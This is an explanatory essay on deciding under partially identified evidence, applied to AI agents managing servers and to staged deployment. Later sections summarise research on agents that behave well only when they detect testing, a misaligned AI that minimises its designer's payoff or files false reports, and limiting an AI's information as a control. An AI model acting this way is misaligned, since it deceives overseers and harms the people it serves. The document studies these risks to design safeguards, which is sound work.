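In Manski's x-pox example, a community can diversify in a way that a single patient can't. Similarly, separate draws protect the 1,000 databases as a group but do little for the owner of any one of them. Whether to use separate draws depends on whose welfare the decision is meant to serve. A developer responsible for all the copies has more reason to diversify than an owner who cares about one database, especially if simultaneous failures would overwhelm the people who repair the databases.

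Separate draws also create a randomised trial if the copies pool their results. When every copy makes the same choice, there is no comparison group, and 1,000 copies can repeat an error for as long as a single copy could. Pooling the mentor's answers also helps, because one answer can spare the other copies from asking, but if that answer is wrong, all the copies will be misled.

Mixing fails here too if one case affects the others, as in a cluster of servers or, in Manski's example, with carbon emissions that affect the whole planet. Suppose any one of the 1,000 copies could destroy a backup system they all share. If each takes the dangerous action with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one does is above 99.99%. For such an action, all the copies should make the same choice, and they should abstain unless the evidence shows that the action is safe.

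## Whether the bounds themselves can be trusted

Whether the evidence shows that an action is safe depends on which states the agent considers possible. Every rule so far takes this set as given, and its guarantee fails if the set omits the true state. Suppose the agent assumes that the unseen success rates, u and v, are within 10 percentage points of the logged rates for the same option. It then calculates that changing every server would keep at least 84% of them running, and that this is at least 10 percentage points more than if it left them alone. But if the engineers had changed the newest hardware, only 66% would run, 16 percentage points fewer than if the agent left them alone. A guardrail fails in the same way if the true theory has zero prior probability.

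Adding states can also do harm. Suppose the 10-point limit is correct, but the agent ignores it and uses the bounds that assume nothing. A maximin agent leaves every server alone and loses between 0.10 and 0.30. A minimax-regret agent that may mix actions leaves 46% of them alone and loses nearly half as much. Dominitz and Manski use the term "incredible certitude" for ruling out too many states without good grounds, and "nihilist" for someone who rules out too few by disregarding credible information.

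### How far the unseen servers may differ

A *sensitivity analysis* relaxes an assumption by degrees to find where the decision changes. The analysis here starts from the assumption that the engineers chose as if by lottery, which makes u equal to 0.9 and v equal to 0.7. It then lets each differ from that value by at most k, while staying between 0 and 1:

|u − 0.9| ≤ k and |v − 0.7| ≤ k.

Dominitz and Manski call this a bounded-variation assumption. The log identifies the effect exactly if k is 0, and the assumption imposes no restriction once k reaches 0.9.

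| k | Welfare, all changed | Welfare, all left alone | Effect of the change | Maximin agent changes | Minimax-regret agent that may mix changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | All | All |
| 0.1 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.10 to 0.30 | All | All |
| 0.2 | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0 to 0.34 | All | All |
| 0.3 | 0.72 to 0.96 | 0.58 to 0.82 | −0.10 to 0.38 | All | 79% |
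| 0.5 | 0.60 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 0.82 | −0.22 to 0.46 | All | 68% |
| 0.8 | 0.42 to 0.96 | 0.42 to 0.82 | −0.40 to 0.54 | Either (tie) | 57% |
| 1 | 0.36 to 0.96 | 0.42 to 0.82 | −0.46 to 0.54 | None | 54% |

At k = 0.1, applying the change is better in every state, so all the rules agree. Above k = 0.2, the change might do harm, and the minimax-regret agent starts to leave some servers unchanged. The maximin agent still applies the change to every server until k reaches 0.8.

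Maximin can be less hesitant than minimax regret. At k = 0.5, a maximin agent makes the change because it guarantees 0.60, while leaving the servers alone guarantees only 0.50. In one possible state, however, the change gives 0.60 and leaving the servers alone gives 0.82. The maximin agent ignores this possible loss of 0.22, but the minimax-regret agent takes it into account and hedges. Maximin guards against low results, including those that come from doing nothing. An agent that keeps the standard treatment unless the alternative is certainly better would stop applying the change once k passed 0.2.

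### Breakdown points

A conclusion's *breakdown point* is the value of k at which it stops holding. For the conclusion that the change helps, it is 0.2. In the May 2024 poll, 54.4% of respondents supported Trump. The conclusion that most of the people approached supported him breaks down if support among those who did not respond was more than about 4.5 points lower than among those who did.

The agent can use a breakdown point to ask an engineer whether the servers that were left alone could have done more than 20 points worse with the change than the changed servers did. The engineer may be able to answer that, although the breakdown point itself doesn't show how large k is.

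Other versions of the question may be easier to judge. When the limit applied to the odds of treatment, the change was certainly better as long as a hidden factor could not have tripled those odds. Tripled odds give the same critical state as k = 0.2, with u at 0.7 and v at 0.9. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) instead lets an assumption fail for a share of the cases. Suppose the unseen outcomes match the log's averages for all but a share λ of each group of servers, and could be anything for that share. The lowest possible effect is then 0.20 − 0.66λ, so the conclusion holds until the assumption fails for about 30% of the servers.

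Sampling error can lower or raise the breakdown point, depending on what the agent wants to know. *Causal Identification under Interference* (2026) first subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the estimate, so that the conclusion also has to allow for sampling error. With a log of 50 servers, 20 of them changed, this lowers the breakdown point from 0.20 to about 0.02 (allowing a 5% chance of error). Montiel Olea and colleagues instead use the point at which a minimax-regret agent should start to hedge, which rises slightly, to about 0.21 if the range is the estimate plus or minus k. An agent could therefore be right, by the second standard, to apply the change to every server while having little confidence that it helps. With a log of 1,000 servers, the two figures are about 0.16 and 0.20.

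### Choosing the limit

*Causal Identification under Interference* recommends comparing a breakdown point with a benchmark on the same scale. Researchers often use the recorded variables as the benchmark, as Montiel Olea and colleagues do in an example with omitted variables. In that example, k depends on how strongly the omitted variables affect who gets the treatment, relative to the recorded ones. If the recorded variables explain 36% of the variation in treatment, the bounds become infinitely wide once the omitted variables affect treatment 80% as strongly as the recorded ones.

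In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) leave out each recorded variable in turn and measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change. They then assume that a hidden factor changes those odds by a similar amount. In a job training study, a random draw decided who was eligible, which gave them a second set of bounds. They loosened the limit on the hidden factor's effect until their own lower bound was no higher than the one from the draw.

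Hidden factors may not resemble recorded ones, and the server log records no features. A company that had run trials of earlier changes could compare each result with what it had inferred from its log. Dominitz and Manski similarly propose following up with people who did not respond to polls and comparing the polls with election results. They add that such evidence is only as good as the assumption that conditions have stayed the same.

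The limit assumed on hidden confounding can have unexpected effects on who gets treated. When Jin and colleagues ignored hidden confounding, the best policy gave job training to nearly everyone. As they allowed for more of it, the policy narrowed to people with more education but lower past earnings. For Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor families, the policy that ignored hidden confounding enrolled no children, whereas the robust policy enrolled children from families with lower incomes and less educated mothers. Worst-case reasoning can favour action because the result of withholding a treatment is uncertain too.

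*Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) tests policy-learning methods in simulations of studies where not everyone takes the treatment offered. The best policy had a worst-case value of 2.884. With 2,000 cases, the average shortfall from that value was 0.017 to 0.036 for methods that allowed for hidden differences between people who comply and people who don't, and 0.084 for a method that assumed there were none. But the simulations scored every policy by its worst case under a fixed limit on those differences, which is what the robust methods aim to maximise. The comparison doesn't show how they would perform if the differences exceeded the limit.

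### When narrow bounds are a warning

Narrow bounds can look like strong evidence even when they rest on false assumptions, which can make bounds narrower than true ones would. Molinari therefore warns against reading very tight bounds as a sign of an informative model. In *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules*, Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy's worst-case loss can exceed its true loss by no more than the combined width of the bounds. Their method works with bounds from any source, but they stress that anyone who uses it also accepts the assumptions behind those bounds.

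An invented case shows how this happens. Suppose an agent assumes that the success rate with the change is the same in four data centres, whose logs give these bounds:

| Data centre | Success rate with the change |
|---|---|
| A | 0.50 to 0.72 |
| B | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| C | 0.86 to 0.98 |
| D | 0.60 to 0.88 |

An analyst who combines data from centres A and B concludes that the common rate is between 0.70 and 0.72. Another who combines data from C and D puts it between 0.86 and 0.88. Both ranges are narrow, but they contradict each other because the centres have no common rate. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2020) proves that this can happen in general when researchers use only some of a false model's implications.

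An analyst who used all four logs would notice the problem, because no single rate fits both A and C. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) suggests relaxing an assumption that the data contradict until it just fits them, and calls the smallest sufficient relaxation the *falsification point*. Here the rates must differ by at least 0.86 − 0.72 = 0.14. The true difference may be much larger, so such data can show that a set is too small but not that it is large enough. A single log can't show even that a set is too small, because every value of k, including 0, fits it.

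Sampling error can hide a conflict between the model and the data. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) explains that the usual confidence region keeps every value that a statistical test fails to reject. If the model is false, the test may reject all but a few values, leaving a small region that looks like a precise estimate. The paper proposes an interval that is never empty, but when the model is false, its coverage guarantee applies to a substitute value defined by the model, which may differ from the true value.

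Sometimes the agent has a rough measurement of the hidden factor, so it doesn't have to choose k. Liu and Ghassami (2026) argue in *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* that limits fixed in advance can be hard to justify, and they derive bounds from such measurements. Suppose a technician had rated each server's health, and among the changed servers, 96% of those rated good ran and 80% of those rated poor did. Under Liu and Ghassami's assumptions, u then lies between 0.80 and 0.96.

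But if the ratings were pure noise, both groups would have the overall rate of 90%, and the same formula would give exactly 0.90 for u. The agent would report complete certainty despite having learned nothing. Liu and Ghassami exclude this case by assuming that the measurement is informative enough about the hidden factor. An agent can't check this assumption directly because nobody recorded that factor.

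### Whether a more intelligent agent would choose better

Dominitz and Manski argue in the May 2026 version of their paper that intelligence is largely the ability to specify a realistic set of states. Once someone has specified the states, the actions and the decision rule, finding the best action is computation, and they don't think computing quickly makes a computer more intelligent than its users. They also don't think probabilities can replace the judgment needed to specify the states. Probabilities must sum to one, so adding a state nobody had thought of automatically makes the earlier ones less credible.

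They see no sign that current machine learning will outperform people at this. In the research they reviewed, developers mostly delete incomplete cases or fill the gaps with artificial values, which means assuming that the missing cases resemble the recorded ones. They found no work that used weaker assumptions and accepted a range. They also fear that developers with very detailed data will believe the problem is gone. They concede that a different kind of AI might one day find an approach that people can't yet imagine.

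Their review overlooked some research. Hruza and colleagues train policies on bounds, and *B-Learner* estimated bounds under hidden confounding in 2023. These methods show that machine learning can work with bounds, but people still chose the assumptions.

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 questions about cause and effect, with real data sets. The model had to specify a research design itself and estimate the effect. It named the right type of design in 81% of cases but got every detail right in only 38%. In 42 cases it left out variables it had to adjust for. In 24 cases, some of them among those 42, it treated an observational study as a randomised trial, apparently because the question contained the word "assignment". An agent that made this mistake with the server log would set k to 0.

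The 38% figure somewhat overstates the problem. Those 24 errors all came from a single study, many others concerned only the name of the quantity to estimate, and stronger models have appeared since. But every question had one accepted design that yielded a single number, so models got no credit for recognising that the data supported only a range.

The evidence on gathering new data is more favourable to AI. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research tasks and interpret the results, while a separate agent wrote and ran the code. They compared each model with the best attempt by a human expert on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Experiments are one of the main ways to resolve an identification problem, so this result counts against a broad reading of Dominitz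 and Manski's scepticism.

The models did worse at deciding whether a result was significant. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. But Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. *rTaste* (2026) cites earlier work that also found research agents weak at judging when evidence is sufficient. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in the human submissions.

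One of their variations comes closer to the problem of missing data. On four tasks, they withheld the scoring method and the data that the models normally used to check their progress, so the models had to guess what the final test would look like. Opus 5.0 often assembled public data sets to match its guess. The older Opus 4.5 mostly checked its progress on a set-aside part of its training data, and those results often predicted the test scores poorly. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06, but with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scoring method, so the comparison is unfair to the models. Opus 5.0 appears to have made much better assumptions about the data it couldn't see than Opus 4.5 did. This is some sign of progress on the skill that Dominitz and Manski doubt, although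 neither model had to judge how misleading a log could be.

A direct test would need a standard for judging which assumptions are credible, and people may not agree on one. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from experienced safety researchers' preferences between research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time.

### What no reasoner can recover

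However good its judgment, an agent that has only the log can't tell the newest-hardware history from the troublesome-servers history, although the effect is −0.16 in one and +0.35 in the other. If it reports a single figure for the effect, that figure will be wrong by at least 0.255 in one of them. If it knows that one of the two histories is true, the best it can do is change 69% of the servers, which limits its expected regret to 0.11. Without any assumptions, the limit is about 0.25.

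These limits follow from arithmetic, so they apply equally to a superintelligent agent. Such an agent might know from other companies that engineers usually try changes on new hardware first, but it would then be relying on outside data and on the assumption that these engineers behaved the same way. It might well be better than people at finding such data and judging whether it applies.

*Better Measurement or Larger Samples?* (2026) offers a way to decide which data to collect by dividing the limit on a policy's regret into two parts. One part shrinks as the sample grows, and the other comes from unrecorded differences between cases. A server log a hundred times as long reduces only the first part, while a record of why the engineers chose each server could reduce the second.

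*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which people choose which language model to use and something unrecorded about them, such as how hard their task is, may affect both the choice and the outcome. The paper proves that a randomised experiment, combined with simulated answers from the models that users did not choose, is enough to identify how good each model is. The ordinary logs then only make the estimates more precise. The proof assumes that a model affects the outcome only through its answer, and that the user's unrecorded traits affect the answer only through what the model sees.

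An agent that manages servers can often run such a trial, but for some decisions nobody can. Dominitz and Manski point out that there is only one climate history, so several climate models may fit it about equally well. A more capable AI could build better models, but it couldn't rerun the past century with different emissions to see which was right.

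## Deciding whether to deploy an agent whose behaviour is only bounded

Anyone who deploys an AI agent faces much the same problem as the agent itself. The agent's record shows what it did under past conditions, but conditions after release may differ. If they do, even a record of unlimited length may not determine what the agent will do.

### What past choices reveal

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an agent's past choices reveal about its later ones. They assume the agent behaves as if it had a *causal model*, an account of cause and effect that also predicts the results of actions in new circumstances. To support this assumption, they cite earlier work showing that agents learn such models if they can adapt to a large enough range of changes in their environment.

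Two more assumptions connect the model to what an observer can see. The first is that the agent is *grounded*, meaning its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every action under the training conditions. The second is that the agent always takes the action its model rates highest, by a measure of success that the observer can also see.

In their example, a medical agent chooses between treatments A and B. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of the patients in training had good blood pressure. Among those patients, half recovered with A and all recovered with B. A hospital now wants to use the agent for patients who all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. Two causal models fit the training data equally well:

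| | Recovery with A | Recovery with B |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the other model | 80% | 40% |

An agent will choose B if it has one model and A if it has the other. In the example, the model that favours B is true. An agent with the other model would have made the right choices throughout training, but would now pick A, which cures 20% of patients, over B, which cures 80%.

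The bounds follow from the same calculation as those for the servers. Nobody observed how the 60% of patients with poor blood pressure would have done with good blood pressure. With the second drug, the recovery rate could therefore be from 0.2 to 0.8 with A and from 0.4 to 1 with B. In the agent's model, B's advantage over A is between −0.4 and 0.8.

More generally, let p be the share of training cases that already had the new condition, and let m(A) and m(B) be the success rates among those cases. If the agent's actions don't affect the condition, an observer can rule out A only when the lowest possible result of B is above the highest possible result of A:

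p m(B) > p m(A) + (1 − p), or m(B) − m(A) > (1 − p)/p.

If p is 0.8, B must have done better in training by more than 25 percentage points for the observer to rule out the other action. If p is one half or less, the observer can't rule out either action, however much better one of them did in training. These bounds are tight, because whenever the inequality fails in both directions, two models exist that both fit the data but lead to opposite choices.

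Ruling out one action may be enough if that action is the dangerous one. Records from several environments make it easier to rule out actions. But if the agent knows only that some part of its environment has changed, and not how, no record can rule out any action. Weaker assumptions about the agent also widen the bounds. If the agent's probabilities can be off by up to 0.1, the lower bound on B's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the agent instead pursues its own definition of recovery, and at least 90% of patients who really recover meet that definition, the bound falls to −0.64.

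*Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) describes a model that takes a data set and estimates the whole identified set for a causal question. This makes the bounds easier to compute but does not narrow them.

Tests before release have a further weakness if the agent can tell that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that good behaviour in a finite set of tests then shows only that the agent is one of the agents that behave well when tested. In the formula above, the new condition is real use, and p is zero. Anyone who wants to rule out different behaviour in real use therefore needs other evidence, such as information about the agent's internal workings, though the theorem doesn't imply that many agents behave differently.

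### Limiting what a misaligned AI can do

A deployer who can't narrow the bounds on an AI's behaviour can still restrict what it is able to do. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who lets an AI decide which patients to treat. The AI is either aligned and tries to maximise the designer's payoff, or misaligned and tries to minimise it. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who benefits, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating.

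One safeguard is to fix the share of patients that the AI treats. Suppose 40% of patients would benefit. With no limit on the share, a misaligned AI would treat the other 60%, for a payoff of −0.6. If the designer fixes the share at 40%, the worst payoff is −0.4, while an aligned AI can still achieve 0.4. In an earlier version of the model, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) had the AI report which patients needed treatment and let the designer act on the report. A misaligned AI could then submit a false report that agreed with all the designer's data and led the designer to treat the wrong 60%.

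Lowering the share below 40% reduces the possible gain and the possible loss equally. At 10%, for example, the payoff lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The designer in the model follows the Hurwicz rule, so with only this safeguard, a designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight shouldn't use the AI at all.

The other safeguard is to limit the information the AI receives. In an example from the 2026 version, 4/9 of patients would benefit. The designer gives the AI only information that doesn't let it single out any group in which fewer than a third would benefit.

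| Arrangement | Best payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI picks 4/9 of patients, any information | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| AI picks 1/6 of patients, any information | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| AI picks 1/6 of patients, limited information | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| No AI | 0 | 0 |

An aligned AI can still find patients who are certain to benefit. A misaligned AI can no longer find patients who are certain not to benefit, and at least a third of those it treats will benefit. If a third of the remaining patients would also benefit, 1/6 is the largest share that could consist entirely of patients who benefit.

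Fudenberg and Liang call the best available combinations of best-case and worst-case payoffs the *risk-reward frontier*. If the designer limits only the share, each unit of possible gain adds a unit of possible loss. Limiting the AI's information gives the designer in the example three units of possible gain for each unit of possible loss. For groups in which most patients benefit, the limit should be reversed, so that the AI can identify patients who clearly shouldn't be treated but not those who clearly should.

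The safeguards work best for groups in which about half the patients benefit. In Fudenberg and Liang's example with three age groups, their formulas imply that the designer should stop using the AI for the oldest group, of whom 10% benefit, once the worst case has 56% of the weight. The threshold is 71% for the middle group, of whom 70% benefit, and 90% for the youngest, of whom about 44% benefit.

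Limiting information is harder in practice than in the model. The designer must know how much the inputs could reveal about a treatment's success without knowing how the inputs relate to success, and Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to derive such limits from real data. A capable AI might also reconstruct withheld facts from the inputs it receives. The worst payoffs assume the extreme case of an AI that always does the most harm possible, so they may be too pessimistic for an AI whose goals differ only partly from the designer's.

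A Bayesian would put probabilities on the AI's beliefs and values instead. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that letting an AI make every kind of decision is then rational only under very strict conditions. A person who learned the AI's beliefs and values would have to agree with its preferences between actions. Handing over one kind of decision requires much less, because an AI with somewhat different values may still do better than the person if it knows more or has better options. But the calculation needs a credible prior about the AI, and the AI's past behaviour may not be enough to form one.

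### Judging an update from an earlier trial

Developers often replace a model soon after a trial has shown what it does. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, ask what the old trial shows about the replacement. They consider systems that alert doctors to patients in danger, in trials that assign hospitals at random to one of several models or to none. For many patients, the new model will give the same output as a model in the trial. But doctors may trust a more accurate model more, so the same alert may have a different effect. Chen and Oberst therefore make three assumptions:

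- For a given patient and output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome.
- One neutral output, such as no alert, has the same effect whichever model gives it.
- Outcomes have known limits. The chance of survival, for example, lies between 0 and 1.

If the new model gives no alert for a patient, results from any trial hospital where that patient would also have had no alert apply directly. If it gives an alert, a trial model that also gave one provides a lower bound on the outcome when it performed worse than the new model, and an upper bound when it performed better. If no trial model gave an alert for such patients, the outcome could be anything within the known limits. Chen and Oberst prove that tightening these bounds requires further assumptions.

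They illustrate the method with a simulation of four equally large groups of patients, numbered here from most to least likely to develop the disease. An alert helps group 1 very little, as might happen if doctors already watch such patients closely. Their assumed survival rates give these results, leaving out sampling error:

| Model | Groups with alerts | Accuracy | Bounds on survival | True survival |
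|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in the trial | 3, 4 | 38% | known | 57% |
| New model P | 2, 3, 4 | 48% | 70% to 83% | 71% |
| New model Q | 1, 2 | 63% | 36% to 63% | 48% |

Q is the more accurate model, but it leads to fewer survivors than P or the best model in the trial. P's lower bound is above 57%, so replacing the old model with P is better in every state, and every decision rule selects it. If Q were the only replacement available, the choice would depend on the rule. Q could raise survival by 6 percentage points or lower it by 21, so a hospital system using maximin would keep the old model, while one minimising maximum regret would use Q in 21% of its hospitals.

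The assumption about performance may fail if doctors check a reliable system less carefully, because its rare errors could then do more harm. A trial of several models can reveal this if the better of two models has worse outcomes in cases where both give the same output. Chen and Oberst recommend such trials, which also leave fewer kinds of case in which nobody has seen the new model's output. The method would be harder to apply to an agent that writes its own commands, because two versions of the agent seldom write exactly the same commands. Someone would have to sort the commands into types and assume that all commands of the same type have the same effect.

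### Full release, partial release or none

Suppose a company is deciding whether to let a new agent manage its servers in place of its engineers, who keep 78% of the servers running. Past tests show only that the agent would keep between 68% and 92% running (these two figures are invented), so deploying it could lower the share by as much as 0.10 or raise it by as much as 0.14. The Bayesian in the table treats every value in that range as equally likely.

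| Share of servers given to the agent | Expected welfare | Lowest welfare | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 58% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| None | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

The Bayesian rule favours full release, maximin favours none, and minimax regret favours releasing the agent to 58% of the servers. So a rule can favour partial release even if the company would learn nothing from it. Staged releases often start small, but none of these rules favours the 10% release, so a company that starts with 10% must expect to learn something from it.

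To see when that is worthwhile, suppose the decision covers two months and releasing the agent to at least 10% of the servers reveals its exact effect by the end of the first month. The company can always end a 10% pilot. The table gives the Bayesian's total expected gain over the engineers across both months. The last column uses less favourable bounds, from −0.14 to 0.10.

| First month | Full release can be withdrawn | Full release can't be withdrawn | Can be withdrawn, less favourable bounds |
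|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.001 |
| 10% pilot | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.019 |
| No release, nothing learned | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |
| No release, effect learned elsewhere | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.021 |

If the agent will probably help and can be withdrawn, a Bayesian company releases it everywhere at once, because it learns as much from a full release as from a pilot. A pilot is better if full release is permanent, or if the agent will probably do harm but might help. When harm is likely, waiting is better than a pilot if the company will learn the effect anyway, such as from another firm's release. A maximin company, like the maximin agent, has no reason to experiment.

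Economists who study AI adoption disagree partly over how people learn about its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks as time passes, and find that adoption should be gradual. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that learning by using AI generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

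Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, justify partial release by the information it provides. In their model, a regulator either allows full release or first requires a test on a limited number of users. The regulator then uses the test results to decide whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it. A tax on expected harm wouldn't work as well, because the regulator doesn't know how harmful the developer believes the system is. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of such a test.

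Manski's proposal for new drugs combines both reasons. Under his adaptive rule, the company would give the agent 58% of the servers in the first month to limit regret, then all or none of them depending on what the company had learned.

The company should choose the pilot's servers at random, because hidden confounding returns if managers choose them. Some harms may appear only at full scale, for example if many copies of the agent overload a shared system. An agent that can recognise a pilot may also behave differently once the company relies on it everywhere. The pilot's results would then be weak evidence about full release, and the company would still have to decide from the original bounds.

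## How language-model agents do when they may decline to act

Before letting an agent manage its servers, a company would want to know whether the agent can tell when a log doesn't show if a change helps. Rovai tests this with simulated logs distorted by hidden factors. *AgentAbstain* tests more broadly whether agents stop when they should, using ordinary tasks in which something has gone wrong.

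### From a tool call to a causal question

Software often checks an agent's command before running it. The usual checks can show that the command is well formed and permitted, but not that it will help. Rovai's verifier, CIVeX, also asks for evidence of the action's effect. It needs to know which variable the action sets, to what value, which outcome it should improve, what it costs and whether it is reversible. It then asks for the average outcome Y if the agent itself set the variable T to the value t:

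E[Y | do(T = t)].

The "do" distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. Of the servers the engineers chose to change, 90% ran. If the agent changed every server, the share that ran could be anywhere from 36% to 96%.

To answer the question, CIVeX needs a *causal graph*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which. A double-headed arrow marks a hidden factor that affects both the action and the outcome. Someone has to supply the graph in advance. CIVeX then applies four rules:

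1. If the action only reads or computes something, execute it. If it is malformed or forbidden, reject it.
2. Otherwise, use the graph to work out whether the data can point-identify the effect, for example by comparing cases with the same recorded background.
3. If they can, estimate the effect and a 95% lower confidence bound. Execute the action if that bound is at least zero and the cost is acceptable, and reject it otherwise.
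4. If they can't, ask for an experiment if the action is reversible and cheap enough, and abstain otherwise.

The lower confidence bound in rule 3 allows only for sampling error, so it is not an end of the identified set.

In Rovai's worked example, an agent is considering whether to add an index to speed up a database table. The graph shows that query and write volumes affect both the use of an index and the time saved, with no hidden factors. After adjusting for the two volumes, CIVeX estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds with a lower confidence bound of 2.85, so it executes the action. If the graph had a double-headed arrow, which marks a hidden factor, CIVeX would experiment or abstain given the same data.

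If the graph is correct and the statistical conditions hold, the probability that CIVeX executes a harmful action is at most 5%. This limits harmful executions as a share of all proposed actions, not as a share of executed ones. An agent that executes 10% of its proposed actions could meet the limit even if half of the executed actions did harm.

### How CIVeX and language models scored

Rovai's benchmark has 1,890 simulated cases from six kinds of work, including service restarts, database migrations and log retention. Each kind of action helps in roughly half its cases, so it is hard to predict from an action's name whether it will help. In 1,050 cases, any hidden factor is weak. In the other 840, Rovai designed the hidden factor to make harmful actions look helpful and vice versa. When CIVeX requests an experiment and a safe one is available, the benchmark supplies data from a randomised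 trial and CIVeX decides again.

The table gives the main results. A false execution means carrying out a harmful action, and the percentages are shares of all cases.

| Verifier | False executions, weak factor | Score, weak factor | False executions, strong factor | Accuracy, strong factor | Score, strong factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle that knows the true effect | 0% | 2.90 | 0% | 100% | 2.76 |
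| CIVeX | 0% | 2.29 | 0% | 84.9% | 2.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning first | 2.3% | 2.08 | 1.0% | 72.2% | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning first | 0.2% | 2.28 | 0% | 65.2% | 1.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-word answer | 5.7% | 1.87 | 10.2% | 74.6% | 1.57 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 1.43 | 0% | 45.5% | 0.99 |
| Policy check based on the raw comparison | 0% | 2.90 | 28.3% | 24.0% | −0.27 |

With strong hidden factors, CIVeX reached 81.1% of the oracle's score. It made no false executions, and its only errors were missed opportunities, which occurred in 15.1% of cases. With weak hidden factors, the policy check matched the oracle and beat CIVeX, so CIVeX's caution lowers its score when the raw comparison happens to be right.

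The language models received the same graph as CIVeX and a summary of the data. The prompt for the reasoning versions also stated rules much like CIVeX's, so the comparison mainly shows how reliably a model applies rules it has been given. Opus did this almost perfectly when the hidden factor was weak. When it was strong, Opus avoided harm but often abstained where CIVeX went on to a successful experiment. (The reasoning models' results for strong factors come from five of the seven runs.)

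When the hidden factor is strong, CIVeX outscores constant abstention only because it can request experiments. When Rovai replaced every such request with abstention, CIVeX's score fell from 2.23 to 0.99, the same as for always abstaining. CIVeX's score barely changed as Rovai made the hidden factor stronger because it used trial data instead of trying to correct the distorted logs. These trials were idealised, and the benchmark doesn't model their realistic costs.

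The scoring favors caution because an agent that refuses a harmful action earns points equal to the harm it avoids. Constant abstention therefore gets 36% of the oracle's score, and CIVeX achieves 70% of the oracle's gain over that baseline. The scoring also makes a harmful execution about one and a half times as bad as a missed opportunity of the same size. A Bayesian agent that is unsure only of an effect's sign should therefore act when it is more than about 61% sure that the action helps, rather than 50%. Rovai tested 20 combinations of penalties for missed opportunities and for acting, and CIVeX beat constant abstention in all of them, but the reward for refusing harm stayed the same.

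The largest risk is a wrong graph. When Rovai tested CIVeX with graphs that treated some recorded factors as hidden, it became more cautious, and correct executions fell from 32.4% to 17.9% of cases. The dangerous error is to leave out a hidden factor that exists. With such a graph and a log of 1,000 servers, CIVeX would estimate that the configuration change raises the share of working servers by 0.20, with a lower confidence bound of about 0.16, and would execute it. If the engineers had changed the newest hardware, the change would instead lower that share by 0.16.

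Rovai also tested CIVeX on 7,470 cases based on an infant health trial, with simulated outcomes. CIVeX executed 10 of the 487 harmful actions. But the graph assumed that the data recorded every confounding factor, so this test shows little about how CIVeX handles hidden ones.

### When the bounds already exclude harm

When the data can't point-identify an action's effect, CIVeX chooses an experiment or abstention, even if the whole identified set is positive. For example, if the engineers changed the more fragile servers, the effect of the change lies between 0.20 and 0.54. Every decision rule would apply the change, but CIVeX would still choose an experiment or abstention because the exact effect is unknown.

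| Rule | With the change | Without it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, any prior within the bounds | Expects at least 0.90 | Expects at most 0.70 | Change all |
| Maximin | Lowest welfare 0.90 | Lowest welfare 0.42 | Change all |
| Minimax regret, with or without mixing | Largest regret 0 | Largest regret 0.54 | Change all |
| Keep the standard unless certain | Lowest effect 0.20 | – | Change all |
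| CIVeX | Not point-identified | – | Experiment or abstain |

Asking the engineers to choose for each server wouldn't help either, since their choices keep at most 78% of servers running. Abstaining loses at least 0.20 per server. A trial that leaves half the batch unchanged loses between 0.10 and 0.27 on that batch, and its result can't change the decision if the assumption about the engineers is right.

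A trial would test this assumption, which is a good reason to run one when the assumption is doubtful. But CIVeX already executes actions on the assumption that a graph has no hidden factor, which is often a stronger one. It would be more consistent to judge each assumption by how credible it is, whether it leads to a single number or a range.

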